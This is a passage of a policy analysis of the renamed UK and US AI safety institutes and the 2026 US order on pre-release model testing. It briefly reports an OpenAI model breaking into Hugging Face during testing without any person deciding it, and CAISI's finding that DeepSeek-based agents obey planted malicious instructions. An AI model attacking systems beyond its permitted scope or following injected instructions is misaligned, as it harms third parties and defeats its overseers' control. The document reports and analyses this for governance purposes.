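| Whose models | All, open or closed, "wherever they come from" | American and adversary systems, with extra checks on the adversaries' for backdoors |
| Competition between countries | Not mentioned | Assess the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition |
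| Standards | Not mentioned | Help industry write voluntary ones and ensure American "dominance" of international ones |
| Other countries' rules | Not mentioned | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

Neither body got any power over developers. CAISI would work through voluntary agreements, as the US AISI had.

Much depends on what counts as a "demonstrable" risk. Evaluators can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by testing it on code with known flaws. In mid-2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that a model might escape its developer's control, so a cautious official could have left that work out. That omission would have been hard to justify after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The criterion is also somewhat circular, because somebody has to study a risk before anyone can demonstrate it.

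"Security" therefore means different things in London and Washington. Kyle meant protecting people from serious harm caused by criminals, hostile states or the models themselves. Lutnick also meant the country's position against its rivals. If a cheap Chinese model became popular with American companies, and tests found it no more dangerous than an American one, AISI would have little reason to study it further, but CAISI would still have to assess how widely Americans were using it.

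CAISI followed this mandate closely in September 2025, when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on cost, performance and popularity as well as security. It found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, and that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often. The test for these narratives measured political bias, a subject that Kyle had ruled out for AISI seven months earlier, but Washington treated it as a security matter because the bias was foreign.

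The two mandates could conflict. When Lutnick told CAISI to resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology, the British government was still promising binding rules for frontier developers, most of which are American.

### The network's move to "measurement"

The international network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator at the same time. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Fast development doesn't explain why the members dropped "safety", though it is a good reason to do more testing.

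More likely, the old name no longer described them. The UK and the United States had both stopped using "safety institute", and France had named its body the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Everyone could accept the word "measurement", including the American delegation, whose parent agency specializes in it.

The members' stated purpose changed along with the name. In 2024 they wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions to address those risks in order to minimize harm". Their one-page mission statement used the word "safety" 15 times. In the 2025 announcement it appears twice, both times in the network's old name, and the words "risk" and "harm" do not appear. These counts exaggerate the change, because the announcement is a press release rather than a mission statement. Even so, the new focus on measuring what models can do is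 narrower than the earlier aim, which included proposing solutions.

The network's first guide to best practice, written for independent evaluators, came out in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guide covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, keeping results comparable, recording and debugging tests, and improving elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, so this work is useful for safety whatever it is called, and it would be equally useful to a company choosing a model for its accounts department.

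In a paper published with the guide, the French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision. Most of the network's members would struggle to answer, since they can't stop a release, whatever their tests find.

### What AISI did under its new name

AISI's budget and published work support Kyle's promise that the work would not change, except on bias. LawAI (2026), a legal research group, puts the institute's funding at £66 million a year and says it has priority access to computing power and pays better than the rest of the civil service. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would increase its annual budget by about 60 percent.

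After it was renamed, AISI expanded its research on alignment, which tries to make models reliably do what people intend. In July 2025, five months after the change, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. Alignment is the best test of whether the renaming damaged AISI's work, because an institute with a strict idea of security would have cut it early. The research has no obvious attacker and no quick benefit for the police or the army. LawAI still describes loss of control as one of AISI's main subjects, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

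Some work on social harms also continued. The AI Security Institute's website features a study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. It also features a comparison of hacking ability in open and closed models. The newest open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Results like these help a government judge how soon criminals will have a capability that only a few companies have now.

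AISI also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. In September 2026, Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute, stepped down as its chief technology officer to become vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), refers to the UK's leadership on "AI safety and security". Narayan, the AI minister, used the same phrase in October, so officials were still using the word "safety" 20 months after Kyle removed it from the institute's name.

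### What CAISI did under its new names

CAISI has accomplished much less. Congress gave the US AISI about $10 million in 2024, and its successor still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI's funding stayed flat after the renaming, while the models it had to test became far more capable.

The US AISI's priorities had begun to change before it was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside scientists working with the institute, and had added a reference to reducing "ideological bias".

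The centre then had trouble keeping a director. One started in April 2026 and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Around April, Lutnick had also invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. By October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under them (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

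The biggest loss was public information. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Secrecy about unreleased models may be part of the reason, since *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order on pre-release testing, also gave the National Security Agency a role. But CAISI could still have published reports on models already available to the public.

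ABC News also reports that the centre's officials were recently told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that hurt the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen at once, and as long as the evaluations stay unpublished, outsiders would see the extra money but couldn't tell whether findings had been altered or buried.

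By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump had signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Some agencies still write "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, which is also the kind of system they most fear losing control of. Read literally, the new name would make such systems the centre's subject and exclude most of the models it tests. Reuters still described the centre as a unit that evaluates advanced models for "safety and capabilities".

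### Protection or lost accountability

Some supporters of testing were relieved in June 2025. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. On this reading, the work survived because officials stopped using the word "safety", which the new administration disliked.

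Congress provides some indirect evidence on whether the name mattered, though nobody can observe what would have happened to an institute that kept its name. In 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored a bill to put such an institute into law as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. So some Republicans were willing to support one before Trump returned, provided its title did not contain "safety". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced another Obernolte bill, which would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding.

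But Carson's optimism depended on lawmakers giving CAISI enough resources and authority. By November 2026, it still had $10 million in funding and no authority over developers. The new name probably helped the centre survive, but it has not been enough to let it do its job well.

The protection argument is harder to apply to Britain, because Labour already supported AISI and was not going to close it. The institute did need goodwill from Washington, which could cut off its access to American models. If the new name was meant to win that goodwill, it worked only partly, since the United States briefly banned AISI's testing in October 2026.

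Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, called the American renaming a "mark of a deeper change" in government priorities, from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". CAISI's later silence makes this look prescient. But the new name did not directly cause the silence, since CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation nearly four months after the renaming, and AISI publishes regularly with "security" in its title. Carvao's wording allows for this, because a name can be a sign of new priorities without causing everything that follows.

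Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had a different worry about Britain. Khlaaf (2025) noted AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could give military AI a "clean chit" before it was ready. She wanted independent evaluation, "insulated from industry partnerships".

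AISI doesn't approve models, so it can't formally clear one for military use. But an army that wants to buy a model could easily treat the absence of bad findings as approval. The government also gave Khlaaf some grounds for her concern about industry. It announced AISI's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services, so the state was testing a company's models while exploring how to use them. In October 2026 it said that OpenAI and Anthropic would give up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which the government is contributing £100 million. The credits cost the companies much less than their face value, and the lab is separate from AISI, but the government now has another reason not to upset the companies.

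Britain still compares well with the United States on public accountability. AISI's directors wrote openly to the prime minister in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The former officials who told the press about CAISI's new reporting line would speak only anonymously, to protect current staff.

### Institutes that kept "safety"

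If an institute's name determined its work, those that kept "safety" should have a broader remit, as Japan's does. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, published an evaluation guide that September that includes fairness, privacy and disinformation in AI safety. A tester following the guide could therefore check a medical system for bias, which the UK's AISI would leave to others. Keeping the word has not led to tough regulation, though, since Japan's 2025 AI law mostly promotes the technology and contains no penalties.

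Canada's institute started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It kept its name even though Evan Solomon, who became AI minister in 2025, said the country had overemphasized warnings and regulation. It also became a partner in AISI's Alignment Project, so a "safety" institute and a "security" institute are supporting the same research. In 2026 it wrote a paper for the network arguing that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods and withhold only sensitive details, such as weapons data. By August, CAISI, which belongs to the same network, was falling well short of that standard.

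Australia chose the word "safety" after other countries had dropped it. In November 2025, two weeks before the international network of institutes changed its name, it announced an AI Safety Institute to address both the risks of advanced models and the harms that people already experience. A week after the announcement, the government published a national plan that included A$29.9 million for the institute and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Australia, Japan and Canada all use "safety" in their institutes' names, but none of them imposes more duties on frontier developers than Britain does.

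Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute. German commonly uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. In the first stage, the Federal Office for Information Security handles "security" and the Federal Network Agency handles "safety". LawAI notes that the decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, although a government official has since suggested a broader institute. Industry associations want to exclude consumer protection and AI ethics because other bodies already deal with them, which is the argument Kyle made about bias.

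LawAI is more concerned about who will see the results. The Federal Network Agency helps enforce the EU's AI Act, so a developer that shares an unreleased model with the institute might worry that the agency will use the findings to ask the European Commission to act. LawAI therefore suggests keeping confidential, company-specific information from both agencies. This would make developers more willing to cooperate, but a regulator could remain unaware of a danger that another part of the same government had already found. AISI has a similar problem because it relies on voluntary access while more politicians want binding rules. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path".

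## Pre-release testing under the 2026 US "innovation and security" order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. His administration had argued against safety rules for the previous year and a half, but the order invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, but within four weeks the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a launch.

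### Mythos and the change of mind

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to a small group of partners through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing.

A model like this helps both attackers and defenders. A hospital could use it to find and patch holes in its own network, but a criminal could find the same holes first. The federal government runs many old computer systems, so it cared a lot about whether defenders would find the holes before attackers did.

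The Week's *AI* attributes the administration's shift to three changes. Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries were drafting their own AI rules, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposed regulation, had lost his post as White House AI czar in March. Mythos is the most convincing explanation, because other countries had been writing AI rules since before Trump returned to office and Sacks still had plenty of influence after losing his post.

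Some of the pressure came from Trump's own side. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", meaning nobody could sell one without the government's approval. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement urged him to make testing mandatory.

### From 90 days to 30

The first version of the order was much milder than that. It would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It called the ceremony off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

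Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had called Trump that morning to warn that a voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies down. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped to persuade the White House. According to The Standard, Musk denied this and said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

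Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary system. Other companies mostly objected to the waiting time, and The Standard cites reports that they wanted 14 days instead of 90.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest companies helped by telling the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful, so it could not put off a decision forever. Trump approved a 30-day version on the night of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone.

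WIRED presents the result as a victory for Wiles over Sacks. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter window and the voluntary design, and says that he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. These accounts are compatible if Sacks failed to stop the order but managed to shorten the window. The licensing clause can't have been a concession for reviving the order, though, because Frazier and Rozenshtein quote it from the leaked May draft, which was also voluntary. Trump signed more or less what he had refused to sign 12 days earlier, except that the window was 60 days shorter.

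The 60-day difference between a 90-day and a 30-day review window matters. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified for review, the government would have had about six models in its queue at any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, called the longer window "a real cost in a fast-moving race".

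Sacks defended the shorter window by saying that companies could comply without delaying any release. This is plausible if a company hands over a model while its own staff are still testing it, but less so if officials find something alarming on day 29. The order has no instructions for that situation.

### What the order provides for

The text in the Federal Register opens by stating that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It adds that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises this as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. On the day of the signing, White House spokesperson Liz Huston praised Trump's approach of "collaborating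 with industry to balance innovation and security".

Much of the order is about the government's own defences. It directs agencies to protect federal networks, hire more cybersecurity specialists, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to good defensive tools, including frontier models. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. The attorney general must prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

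Section 3 covers the review of new models. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process that works roughly like this:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
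3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53 used the computing power that went into training it. In principle a capability threshold is better, because it would cover a small model that is very good at hacking and exclude a much larger one that is not. But companies can't check their own models against a classified test, whereas they can calculate how much computing power they used. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the decision, instead of a civilian body such as NIST, the parent of CAISI. NIST has only a consulting role.

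The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be long before its public release. For example, a company that plans to give its model to a group of banks on 1 September would give it to the government on 2 August. The public might get the model in October, or never, because the order does not limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. WIRED and other outlets described the window as 30 days before public release, but the text allows the government to receive the model earlier than that.

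Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers could not opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That seems too strong for unreleased models, since nothing in the order's text requires a company to hand one over. The NSA can test a model already on the market without asking, as any other customer can.

Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, so officials cannot cite that section as authority to require a licence, but the government keeps all its other legal powers, including its power over exports.

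### An order without the word "safe"

Trump's order does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". It uses "risk" once, in a list of protections for companies that share their models, to refer to insiders at government agencies who might leak the models. It also omits "trustworthy", which Biden's order used to describe AI, but it does use "trusted" in the phrase "trusted partners", which refers to customers.

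The lack of safety language in Trump's order is a poor guide to how far the government was prepared to involve itself. The order set up a period of government access before each release. Biden's "safe, secure, and trustworthy" order required companies to report on their training and testing, but it didn't include such a period.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review unless it was also good at hacking. This is narrower than the administration's own AI Action Plan, which had also recommended tests for weapons risks. The order does not cover loss of control.

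OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why that last omission matters. No person had decided to carry out the cyberattack, so a promise to prosecute people who hack with AI would not have deterred anyone. It also happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a check shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it.

### Anthropic's models and the export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the controls as a ban on foreigners using it. Export controls normally stop companies from selling sensitive technology abroad. These also ended public access for Americans, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality. Public access returned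 on 1 July.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. The government justified the controls with verbal evidence, and no expert-led evaluation was reported. If Anthropic's account is right, the company lost its product even though it had already done roughly what developers are asked to do under the order.

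The motive is also unclear. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over limits on the military use of its models, and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were less worried about the model than keen to hurt a company they disliked. There is no proof of this, but also no published evaluation that could refute it. A written standard is useful partly because a government acting in good faith can point to it.

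### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, introduced the limited release on social media with the words "Bad news". According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), the company added that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

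| | The order's text | Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts the process | The developer | The Commerce Department | The government, by request |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | No | Formally, yes |
| Length | Up to 30 days, before release to partners | 19 days without public access | At least 12 days of limited access |
| Public criteria | None, because the benchmark is classified | None | None |

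Both cases came before the order's 60-day deadline of 1 August, when the framework for voluntary review did not exist yet. They are therefore better evidence of how much a company can rely on the word "voluntary" than of how the framework works. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor, and its lawyers were unlikely to recommend refusing without knowing whether the two cases were connected.

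Nineteen days and twelve days are both shorter than the 30 days the industry had accepted, but a company can plan around a 30-day window it knows about in advance. Businesses that had built products on Fable lost it after launch with no date for its return, which probably hurt them more than a longer but scheduled delay would have. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Trump had cited the same harms when he refused to sign the May draft.

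### Whether this was licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step did. It says the government was deciding which models needed its attention, who could use them early and when the public could have them. Conner repeated the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare.

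People with very different politics agree that the result is a form of licensing. The Cato Institute called it "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Dean Ball, who wrote it, had helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, so he was unlikely to be looking for reasons to oppose the White House. He was also about to join OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), which had an obvious interest in the question. According to SmarterX, he would replace model-by-model clearance with government-certified auditors who check each company against its own published safety framework.

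The administration rejects the description. In July a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reported, from two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. These statements could both be true, because a government that controls the list of early customers has considerable power over a release even without formally approving it.

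A better defence of the administration is that Mythos was dangerous and somebody had to act. Conner partly accepts this, writing that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The remaining criticism is about procedure. A pharmacist who applies for a licence can read the requirements, gets a decision with reasons, and can appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of the power the government used in June, but it suggests a better procedure than Anthropic got.

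Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order continues Trump's existing approach, extending to AI his preference for governing through personal discretion and deals with powerful companies. The order cites no specific statute and never defines "trusted partner". Large developers could help write the rules, become trusted partners and shut out smaller competitors. Vance had warned in Paris that incumbents often gain from safety rules, and the article argues that they can gain just as much from the absence of rules. The June controls complicate this argument, because Anthropic was as much of an incumbent as anyone. The controls are consistent with it only if the advantage goes to companies that stay on good terms with the White House.

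*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026), by a member of a New York University research centre, is more hopeful about the order's design. It argues that cybersecurity is the one area where a firm threshold is feasible, because a model either exploits a given flaw or it doesn't, whereas experts disagree about how to tell whether a model would help someone build a bioweapon. It concludes that the benchmark gives Congress most of what it needs for a mandatory review. A shorter version, published under the same title by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026), calls this a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. On this view, the order's main fault is that a voluntary system can't bind reckless developers, who most need the constraint.

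The point about measurement is sound, but officials can use a benchmark only to identify a powerful model, not to decide what to do about it, because the ability that makes a model dangerous in a criminal's hands also makes it useful to a hospital. Officials would still have to decide whom to trust and for how long, and problems with those decisions began in June.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

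Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains on the group's behalf. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements.

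On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It cited three exemptions, which protect classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. It also lists a draft executive order dated 24 May, so officials were working on the text again three days after Trump called off the signing.

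The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The framework was still secret as of early November.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and foreign governments would learn which weaknesses worry American officials. These risks are a much stronger reason to withhold the benchmark than the procedure, since a rule requiring the government to answer a developer within ten days, for example, would not help a hacker.

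The secrecy also undermines any claim the administration might make about innovation. Outsiders can't check whether the burden on developers is light, because they don't know what the framework requires. Frazier and Rozenshtein had made the enabling claim for the order in May, arguing that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure might hesitate to use new models without some assurance about the risks. A review whose results these buyers never see gives them much less assurance than a published one. Conner also lists foreign access among the open questions, including whether the framework lets developers share models with other governments. This question became a practical one in October, when Britain briefly lost testing access.

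### Calls to slow down

Everyone in the dispute over the order agreed that delay was a drawback, but they disagreed about how much delay was justified for the sake of security. In the second half of 2026, a growing number of people inside the AI companies began to argue that delay could itself be the goal.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

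Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

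Amodei's upper figure, 90 days, is the same delay that the industry had found too long in May. But the May draft concerned release outside the company, while his wait concerns use inside it. A developer could sell its new model to the public during those 90 days, as long as it didn't use the model to work on a successor. Even so, the proposal is hard to reconcile with most innovation-compatible framings. The light-burden claim doesn't fit, because the wait is meant to slow developers down. The enabling claim might still hold if a slower pace made people trust AI more, but Amodei's case doesn't depend on it. That leaves the balance claim, with much more weight on the harm avoided than any government had given it in public.

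Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The accusation is fairly strong against the evaluators and risk assessments, because of their fixed costs. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply after a company builds a much stronger model and so would restrain whichever company is ahead. In November 2026 that was often Anthropic.

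Officials in Washington and London did not adopt the language of slowing down. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House on 29 September, the day of Trump's "superintelligence" order. Vance explained at the event why the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In Britain, Prime Minister Burnham's four principles for AI did not include a slower pace. Whether a government elsewhere has adopted such language remains unclear.
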